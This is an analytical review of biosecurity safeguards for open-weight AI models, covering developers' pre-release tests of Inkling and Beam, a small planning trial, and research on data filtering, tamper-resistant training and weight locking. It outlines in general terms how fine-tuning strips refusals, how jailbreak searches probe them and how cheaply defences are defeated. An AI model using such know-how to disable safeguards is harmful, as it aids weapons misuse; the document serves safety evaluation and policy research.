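Few open-weight developers are known to have followed OpenAI in fine-tuning a model as an attacker might before releasing it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a simpler version of this test for the 2026 Inkling models but gives no scores. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports far more biological results and a small human trial, but no test of a fine-tuned version.

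Researchers increasingly treat this kind of test as essential. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider malicious fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues call such testing necessary before release. Developers have been slower to adopt it. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten organisations and found that, as of October 2025, only OpenAI had reported testing an altered version of its model.

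### Inkling

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) suggests that Thinking Machines, an American company, may decide case by case which models to open, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse. Murati, who leads Thinking Machines, was at OpenAI at the time.

Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests and tested them for dangerous knowledge and skills. It found that the altered versions provided no new uplift on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company credits OpenAI with the framework for this work, but OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology. Thinking Machines describes only removing refusals, so its study doesn't cover an attacker who wants to add to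 the model's knowledge.

The result is also hard to check without scores. Reflection later ran Inkling on the text-only Virology Capabilities Test and got 55.5%, the second-highest score among 13 open-weight models. "Comparable to existing models" fits that score, since GLM-5.2 got 56.4%, but it could also describe a mid-ranked model. Inkling also answered at least 64% of the questions that SecureBio thinks a public model should refuse, so it isn't surprising that removing its refusals revealed little.

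Thinking Machines had FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, test its models for dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, and had three other groups test for different problems. It released the models because it judged them unlikely to add materially to the risk that other open-weight models already posed. It also considered whether features such as image and audio input could make harmful abilities easier to use, which usefully supplements a comparison of benchmark scores. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework, including conditions for stopping a release.

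### How Reflection trained and tested Beam

Reflection, an American start-up, published the weights of Beam on 16 October 2026, a day after Meta released Muse Spark Open. Beam has 501 billion parameters and is Reflection's first open-weight model.

Reflection trained one version of Beam for general ability and another for safe behaviour, then trained the final model to imitate both. The safety version learned first from examples of reasoning about harmful requests, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% but cut answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. Training the final model to imitate both versions reversed about half of the rise in refusals and most of the drop in answers.

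The data filtering was less thorough, at least for biology. Reflection removed sexual content and personal information from the pre-training data, and says it will add filters for individual harms in future. It reports excluding hacking material such as malware code, but describes no equivalent for hazardous biology. Beam's protection against biological misuse therefore appears to depend mostly on refusals.

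As released, Beam refuses more than most open-weight models. On SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark it refused 64.6% of the questions it should have refused, behind Meta's Muse Glimmer at 77.1% and just ahead of the larger gpt-oss at 61.3%. The other ten models refused 35.9% or fewer. Beam also answered 97.2% of the harmless questions, so it did not get this result by refusing everything that mentions a virus. (SecureBio's own run gave gpt-oss only 47.1%, so scores from different runs aren't directly comparable.)

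Reflection also reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's own test, the highest rate of any model it compared. That test scores answers in much the same way as Beam's safety training did, which probably gives Beam an advantage. Even so, biological weapons were Beam's weakest category, at 83.3%.

To measure Beam's knowledge, Reflection tested it and 12 other open-weight models on four question sets written by SecureBio.

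| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 | Expert comparison score | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology, text only | 52.0% | 50.5% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Human pathogens | 61.0% | 60.0% | 31% | 1st |

Beam scored well above the experts on all four tests. Compared with the other models, it was average on general biology and at or near the top on the two tests closest to dangerous work, although the top five models on the human pathogens test were within about a percentage point of each other. All 13 models beat the experts on that test, so it can no longer show that a model lacks relevant knowledge.

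Reflection also tested the models as agents on two ABC-Bench tasks involving DNA sequences, and Beam ranked 11th on both. On one task, its average score was 27.9%, but its best of three attempts averaged 51.6%, which ranked fifth. A reviewer had urged OpenAI to allow repeated attempts in every gpt-oss test, but OpenAI had expected little benefit. Beam's result, which comes from only ten sequences, suggests that the benefit can be large.

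### Did Reflection test a fine-tuned version?

Reflection tested Beam with hostile instructions and in compressed formats, and the outside firm Gray Swan ran an automated search for ways around its refusals. Gray Swan found that attempts on biological topics rarely succeeded, though repeated attempts worked in some scenarios. All of these tests used the released weights, and the technical report describes no adversarial fine-tuning.

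The omission matters less for the question sets than it would for a model that refused most of them. Beam refused only 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, and leaving those out raises its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%, so a version without refusals would probably score about the same. By contrast, the released gpt-oss refused all of OpenAI's long-form questions.

The Beam results can't show how much difference further training on biology would make. Reflection expects people to train the model further, since it presents Beam as a base for fine-tuning and released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company also published ready-made fine-tuning code and tools for measuring how customisation changes the model's abilities and guardrails. Those tools should help responsible companies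 avoid weakening the safeguards by accident. Reflection could presumably have used them to run at least the simpler test that Thinking Machines ran.

### The trial against Kimi K3

Reflection also ran a planning exercise about a dangerous virus, which involved no laboratory work. It recruited 20 people with no background in science or engineering and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that Reflection chose as its baseline. They had five hours to write a plan with only the model to help them, and they didn't know which model they were using.

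An expert then scored the plans on 14 points, with extra credit for plans that got further through the necessary stages. Nemesys Insights, which worked with Amazon on the 527-person planning exercise, developed the scoring system with outside specialists.

Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant but describes it as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam. It also concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

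The trial can't support that last conclusion, because it had no group without a model. Even with thousands of participants, this design would only show whether Beam helped more or less than Kimi K3. If both models helped a lot, the two groups could still get similar scores.

Ten people per group is also far too few to rule out a rare success. If Beam enabled one novice in ten to write a plan as good as the best one in the trial, a group of ten would still produce no such plan about 35% of the time. If it enabled one in four, that would happen about 6% of the time. The shares of people who scored above zero, 10% with Beam and 20% with Kimi K3, differ by a single person. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 200 people in each group.

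A few unusually able or persistent people could account for most of the risk from biological weapons, since most users have no interest in them. The person who scored 56 therefore matters when assessing that risk, even if it makes sense to treat them as an outlier when estimating how much a model helps a typical user. It is unclear from the trial whether this person did well because of Kimi K3, their own ability, or both. A useful follow-up would be to give many more people each model, include a group with only the internet, and look closely at the best plans.

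If Beam had enabled half of these participants to score above zero, there would have been only about a 1% chance that one or none in a group of ten scored above zero. So Beam probably doesn't enable most people without scientific training to make measurable progress on such a plan in an afternoon. But because so many participants scored zero, the scoring may have missed smaller improvements, and a motivated person would have more than an afternoon.

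Reflection treats the trial as one piece of evidence and says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models. It rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", its term for a model that doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The benchmark comparison supports that rating better than the trial does.

### What other developers have disclosed

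Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the model's weights on 26 July 2026, ten days after announcing it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks at release. Much of the public evidence about its biological knowledge comes from Meta and Reflection, which tested it as a comparison for their own models.

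The table combines Casper and colleagues' review with earlier findings from Ho and Berg on biological testing and from METR on companies' safety policies. "Not published" applies to the model or date given. "Not established" means that these sources don't settle whether the developer published anything, and it may well have.

| Developer | Biological tests reported | Altered version tested | Data filtering | Outside reviewers | Release threshold |
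|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection (Beam) | Seven benchmarks and a 20-person planning exercise | None in the technical report | General filters; none described for biology | Gray Swan and two red-teaming firms | No material increase in risk over similar open-weight models |
| Thinking Machines (Inkling) | Described without scores | Yes, with refusals removed | None described in its safety post | FAR.AI | No material risk beyond existing open-weight models |
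| Moonshot (Kimi K2 and K3) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not published as of June 2025 | Not published for Qwen3 | One to three sentences for Qwen3 | Not established | Not published as of December 2025 |
| Z.AI (GLM) | Not established | Not published for GLM-4.5 | Not published for GLM-4.5 | Security partners for GLM-5.3, on hacking | Red lines proposed in a framework its staff co-wrote |
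| Google (Gemma) | Not established | Not published for Gemma 3 | One to three sentences for Gemma 3 | Not established | Company-wide policy |
| Mistral | Not published as of June 2025 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not published as of December 2025 |
| Nvidia (Nemotron) | Not established | Not published for Nemotron-Nano | One paragraph for Nemotron-Nano | Not established | Company-wide policy |

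For data filtering, Casper and colleagues recorded how much each developer wrote about making its data safer, but did not assess whether the methods worked or covered biology. Some of the longer descriptions concern safety examples added late in training, which do not keep hazardous knowledge out of the model. Casper and colleagues also stress that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it.

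Most of the models in their review date from 2025, and these companies have since released much stronger ones. Reflection tested several of these newer models as released. On requests related to biological weapons, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max refused or redirected 61.1%, Kimi K3 63.0%, GLM-5.3 65.7% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 67.1%. Each of the four refused at most 35.9% of the BioTIER questions. The rates probably differ because more of the BioTIER questions look like ordinary research.

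Z.AI has the clearest standard to meet in future releases, because its staff helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which also calls for audits with full access to the weights. The framework came out in November 2026, about three months after GLM-5.3, so the next GLM release will be a fairer test of whether the company follows its own researchers' advice.

Several developers have also published companion filters, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Nvidia's NemoGuard. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard later in 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* describes it as a pair of models that classify messages according to a safety policy the developer writes. They are fine-tuned versions of the gpt-oss models, released under the same Apache 2.0 licence. Repeating OpenAI's biological tests on them would probably have added little, because the original weights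 were already public and the worst-case test had covered much more aggressive fine-tuning.

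## Can a safeguard be built into the weights so that it lasts?

Most open-weight developers depend heavily on refusal training to prevent biological misuse, but anyone who downloads a model can weaken that training. Researchers have tried more durable approaches, including filtering the training data, training a model to withstand tampering, and altering the weights so that further training barely works. Data filtering has held up best in tests on language models, but it has done much worse in models of DNA. No known method is permanent. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this too much work for most people.

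### Why refusal training wears off so easily

A language model learns most of what it knows during pre-training. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data, and changes what the model will say much more than what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. A little more fine-tuning can restore those abilities. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss fit this description, since the altered model could answer questions that the released version refused.

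Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may make it less safe without knowing.

Unlearning methods try to go deeper by removing particular knowledge from a finished model, but most have turned out to be shallow too. Researchers usually measure durability in fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model has seen a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues say that designers often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, but that the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps in tests by others.

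### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, tested whether a model is harder to modify for harmful use if it was never trained on the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design, but the training data for some left out the documents most relevant to biological threats.

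The filter first ran a keyword search, which cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then judged the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, or 8.4% of the pre-training documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final training stage.

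O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on the biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of fairly harmless knowledge related to weapons. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the items that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

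They then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. This is a considerable advantage for filtering, because most people fine-tune models for harmless reasons.

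The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats, on the theory that this would work better than leaving it ignorant. It didn't, and the training often raised the model's score on the biology questions, perhaps because even false documents made it more familiar with the subject.

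Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with what earlier safeguards withstood, but O'Brien and colleagues admit that it isn't much in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200.

O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly hazardous equivalent would take rarer expertise. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. The difficulty would also largely disappear if someone published such data.

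It is also unclear how well the result applies to commercial models. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, couldn't process images and weren't trained as chatbots. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini is discouraging but inconclusive, because it mainly tested the effect of reducing biology data of all kinds. Casper and colleagues think the mixed results mean that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on the details.

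Developers mostly don't publish those details. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pre-training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked that the filter worked. A company that says it "filtered" its data could have used something like the *Deep Ignorance* method or something far weaker.

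### When the missing information comes from outside

Data filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. This weakness is realistic because anyone can connect a private copy of a model to a search engine.

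Circuit breaking did better here, because it made the models worse at using text supplied to them. Models with both methods resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can look up easily found information themselves, so a model probably provides little uplift by supplying it. This seems too optimistic for anything complicated, because a model can also explain a source, compare it with others and apply it to the user's problem. But a model that knows nothing about a subject may do this badly. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than other people at searching for answers in their own field, and that the same may be true of models. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models. A test would be useful because the answer largely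 determines how much filtering protects against someone with internet access.

### Models of DNA and proteins

Developers of biological AI models have even more reason to want filtering to work. Refusal training depends on a model receiving requests in words and recognising harmful ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains that genomic and protein models mostly handle biological sequences, which don't show what the user intends. Their developers therefore have to rely on other measures, and *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) calls filtering the "de facto mitigation of choice".

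The best-known example is Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all forms of life. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from the training data. At release, Evo 2 did badly on tasks involving these viruses, which suggested that the exclusion had worked.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests to check whether the effect would last. In one test, the model predicts how mutations affect viral proteins, and the researchers compare its ranking with laboratory measurements. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1, and no relationship would give 0. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 scored 0.03 as released and 0.16 after further training on viral data. The second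 score is close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. Wei and colleagues also found that the released model already contained some relevant information that its ordinary output didn't reveal.

Exclusion probably fell short for two reasons. First, the missing data are easy to get. Public databases hold enormous numbers of viral sequences, whereas O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text about biological threats to be scarce and expensive. Second, viruses share many patterns with living things, so a model trained on everything else has already learned much of what is needed to model viruses. Wei and colleagues found that training on some viruses improved the model's performance on their close relatives, but much less on distant ones, which suggests that narrow exclusions are especially weak.

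These results count against the filter, but they don't show that Evo 2 is dangerous. A correlation of 0.16 explains less than 3% of the variation in the rankings, and ESM 2 performed about as poorly. Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities are limited and not readily exploitable. They also tested only one filtered model, because few developers had used filtering for safety.

However, other evidence supports the same conclusion. Black and colleagues also fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral data, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that it regained a modest ability on a related task. The review describes a similar problem with ESM3, a protein model that could still reconstruct known hazardous proteins after its developers had removed sensitive sequences from the training data. Restoring what a filter removed could matter much more if later models are much better at biology in general.

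### Training a model to resist tampering

The other main approach adds resistance after the model's initial training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed an influential early version called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model. After each simulated attack, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The training is also meant to preserve the model's useful abilities.

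Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. For biosecurity, they ran 26 fine-tuning attacks, typically of 500 steps, and compared TAR with several other methods, including the unlearning methods RMU and LLMU.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
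| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

All three methods appear to have removed most of the knowledge before the attacks, but only TAR kept most of it out afterwards. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 percentage points, and that score excludes the biology TAR was meant to remove. The average loss across biology, chemistry and hacking was 10.6 points. Few developers would accept that in a model that has to compete with others.

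TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some attacks that differed from those used in training.

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this study and a later one by Che and colleagues found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because of these findings and partly because it was resource-intensive and delicate to use.

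*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) retested TAR on a newer Llama model. In four of the five settings, about 65 to 125 steps raised the WMDP biology score from 29% to more than 60%. In the fifth, TAR held for the whole test of roughly 500 steps. The original result and the retest can both be correct, because durability depends heavily on the attack setup. But an attacker can try many setups and needs only one that works, so the result where the safeguard did worst is the most relevant to a release decision.

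The same caution applies to the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, which come from the project's own tests. O'Brien and colleagues say other kinds of tampering could probably get more out of their models. Their figure is better explained than TAR's was, since knowledge a model never learned is harder to draw out, but it would be worth having a sceptical outside group try to break the safeguard in fewer steps.

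Researchers are still working on this approach. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes simulating larger attacks during training, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) addresses why such defences erode as fine-tuning continues.

### Locking the weights

Weight locking is meant to make a model hard to fine-tune for any purpose. Rosati and colleagues start from the standard result that the number of training steps a model needs depends on the curvature of its error, meaning how abruptly the slope of the error changes as the weights change. High curvature forces the trainer to take small steps to avoid overshooting. Even with the best standard methods, the number of steps in the standard guarantee grows with the square root of the maximum curvature, so 100 times the curvature means about ten times as many steps.

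SpecDef greatly increases the curvature in selected parts of the model and compensates elsewhere, so that the model's answers stay the same. The developer applies it once, before release. Applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds, so it needs far less compute than TAR. At high enough settings, the fine-tuning steps become so small that they have almost no effect.

Rosati and colleagues also proved that someone who understands this protection well enough can restore fast training, and that the work required grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, so a cleverer version of the same idea won't solve the problem. They suggest that such methods are useful for preventing accidents and hardening safeguards when nobody is deliberately attacking them, which is a much smaller benefit than biosecurity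 advisers are looking for.

*Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking* (Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues, 2026) applied the lock to Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2. The lock held against the two standard ways of fine-tuning, one of which left the model worse at some virus-related tasks than before. An informed attacker restored the model's ability to predict whether a virus causes disease, but needed more computing power to do it.

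*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, which shares three authors with that study, therefore treats locking as a supplementary safeguard that needs continued testing. A lock probably stops people who follow ordinary fine-tuning instructions, but it gives much less protection against the skilled, well-funded attacker whom OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several concern whether data filtering will keep working as models grow. Training data now include many languages, images and video, while much of the research on filtering has used English text and small models. It is also unclear whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that a filter rightly kept, which better filtering alone wouldn't prevent.

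A more basic problem for tamper-resistant training is that there may be a limit to how deeply any method can remove knowledge a model has already learned. Casper and colleagues suggest running these methods for longer, using them during pre-training, or studying models that truly lack knowledge of a subject and trying to imitate them. They also consider safeguards against retrieval unsolved once an attacker can alter the weights. These safeguards would stop a model from using harmful information that someone supplies.

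Tests of tamper resistance are also limited. Most studies cover only fine-tuning, although other changes to a model can also weaken its safeguards. Researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as steps, tokens or computing power, which makes their results hard to compare. No existing set of tests covers the full range of tampering, and developers have no accepted standard for showing that a safeguard is durable.

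Even a good test wouldn't settle how much durability is enough. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it isn't clear whether anyone can make a safeguard resistant enough to be a meaningful barrier, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. According to the forum post on tamper resistance, nobody had rigorously studied how model size affects durability. If larger models need many more steps, and each step costs more, a safeguard that costs $200 to defeat in a small model might be a serious obstacle in a large one, but if they need fewer steps because they learn faster, size could help the attacker.

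### The cost to legitimate biology

Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people who study and treat disease. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A model that knows little about human viruses is less useful for this work.

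An imprecise data filter can remove useful knowledge along with hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that its filters removed many harmless documents. Its finding that general ability didn't suffer is about subjects outside biology, and benchmarks of general knowledge would probably not show whether a model had become worse at tasks such as helping a hospital laboratory identify an unusual infection. Developers who filter should test for such losses as well as for hazardous knowledge.

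Vaccine researchers can fine-tune a filtered genomic model on the public data it lacks, which may take only some time and computing power, but attackers can do the same. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) instead aims to make weights resist any adaptation, harmful or not. A lock that worked would remove one of the main reasons for publishing weights, and a biologist who wanted to adapt the model would need an unlocked copy from the developer.

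Giving fuller versions only to vetted researchers would reduce these drawbacks. *Position*, a paper that favours restricted release, argues that only a small community legitimately needs the most advanced biological models. This argument is more convincing for specialised protein-design models than for a general-purpose language model, which doctors, students and small companies use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could filter the training data and then let trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge. An open-weight developer could offer trusted users the same database, but couldn't stop other people from connecting the model to their own databases.

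How much filtering hampers biologists also depends on what developers choose to remove. Marshall and colleagues would filter out only the most dangerous of their three tiers. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing benchmark as their target, so they didn't have to set a boundary themselves, as the developer of a commercial model would. A narrow filter spares most biologists, but it also leaves more related material from which a model might infer what is missing.

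## Is it sound to judge a new model against models already public?

No known safeguard inside the weights is permanent, so developers often defend an open release by comparing the new model with models that people can already download. Meta did this for Muse Glimmer, Thinking Machines for Inkling and Reflection for Beam, and the comparison was part of OpenAI's case for gpt-oss. The comparison is a reasonable way to estimate how much danger one release adds, but on its own it is a poor rule for deciding what to release, because every model in a long series can pass the comparison while the total danger keeps rising.

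### The argument for marginal risk

If a public model can already help with a dangerous task, a second model that is equally good at that task changes little for people who want such help, because they can get it from the first. Withholding the second model would still deprive researchers, companies and other legitimate users of whatever it does better.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the fullest statement of this argument. They allow comparisons with older technologies, closed models or another relevant reference point, and they set out six steps for assessing marginal risk:

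1. Name the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though they added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. One of the six was the 2023 exercise with Llama 2 by Gopal and colleagues, which neither estimated the existing risk nor gave evidence of an increase. The framework doesn't always favour openness. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added considerable risk and that good defences were hard to imagine.

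Others have since defended the approach in more limited forms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers marginal risk usually preferable when AI worsens an existing danger, as long as developers express the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Tse and colleagues hold that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. Comparison is also more practical, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure their absolute probability well, and it is easier to tell whether one model is more capable than another.

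A new model's benefits, like its risks, should be judged against models already public. If an equally capable model is already public, people can already use it to study AI safety or to keep confidential records on their own machines. The second model mostly adds competition, choice and whatever it does better. Kapoor and colleagues say that a release decision should weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks, but that their framework has no way of doing this. They also acknowledge that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

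### Small steps add up

In an example with invented numbers, developers test their models for dangerous biological ability and count a score 5 points above the best public model as significant. A model becomes too dangerous to publish once it scores 20 points above the model that was the best public one at the start. Each new release scores 3 points more than the last.

Every release passes, because each model scores only 3 points above the previous one and the limit is 5. The first six models score 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 points above the starting point, and the seventh, at 21, crosses the danger line. Its developer can truthfully say that the model added no more than any of the others did. If the developers had measured each model against the starting point instead, the second would have failed with a rise of 6 points.

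Real tests are also imprecise. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. If a test can't reliably detect a rise of less than 12 points, two successive models can each score 11 points higher than the last and cross the line without anyone finding a significant increase. This gives developers an incentive to run smaller tests, since a test with fewer questions or participants is more likely to find no significant difference.

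Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that developers should consider absolute risk as well as risk relative to public models, because a series of open releases could push the frontier to High capability or beyond without any single model making a clear jump. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn in their 2026 report that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one even if each looks acceptable. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compared the problem to a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly coming to the boil.

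The measured risk of a new model depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available. Measured against a fixed pre-AI baseline, risk grows as models improve, whereas a post-AI baseline itself rises as riskier models are released. The paper reviews safety policies and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds a mixture of baselines and warns that shifting ones could hide a rise in absolute risk.

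Supporters of marginal risk can reply that defences improve too. If DNA screening, disease surveillance and vaccines got better quickly enough, the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous would rise as models advanced. Tse and colleagues account for this by making the acceptable level of risk depend partly on how well society could withstand the harm. They also accept that small increases compound, and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. These are sensible additions, but a developer would need evidence that defences are improving, and there is little so far.

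### The least cautious developer sets the baseline

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied partly on comparisons with Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. Reflection and Meta both used Kimi K3 as a comparison. Moonshot's Kimi models have therefore been part of the baseline for three American releases, although it isn't clear whether Moonshot assessed them for biological risk. When a company releases a capable model without much testing, it makes it easier for other developers to justify their next releases.

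Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, examined this practice in October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly allowed comparisons with competitors' models. The researchers support assessing marginal risk in general but worry that comparing against competitors' models lets the least responsible company set the standard for the industry. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

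Some regulators compare new systems with existing ones. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport that a new system must not be more dangerous than the current state of the art. However, a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays about the same, whereas a new open-weight model adds to the older models, which remain available.

An exchange under the forum post *marginal risk is bs* begins with an example of how misleading it can be to look only at the risk each developer adds. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2%. If one of them stops, the other two still pose a risk of 96%, so each developer can truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, even though the risk would fall to zero if all three stopped.

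The defenders' best reply is that the existing models are a fact. Withholding Beam would not have removed Kimi K3 from anyone's computer, and a developer that ignores this may give up real benefits for almost no gain in safety. This is right about a single decision, provided that the new model really is a close substitute for the old one. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the total misuse risk to stay the same when a company relaxes its safeguards to match a competitor's, and they apply just as well to open releases:

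- **Attackers must know about the existing model.** Some may know only the most famous models, and a release by a well-known company could bring a capability to their attention.
- **They must be able to switch to it easily.** For many people who could run Muse Glimmer, Kimi K3 is far too large to be a realistic alternative.
- **The two models must not be more useful together.** An attacker can use each model for what it does best, so a model with uneven scores, like Beam, could fill a gap even if it is unremarkable overall.

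Benchmark scores don't show whether any of these conditions is met. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared models only on scores, and that models could also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune, or in how often they make things up.

Even if all three conditions hold, a developer's decision may influence what others do later. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says that if companies compared their models with those they expected competitors to release, each might behave recklessly partly because it thought the others would. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects using comparisons with earlier open models to justify new open releases, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

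### Altered models and unaltered rivals

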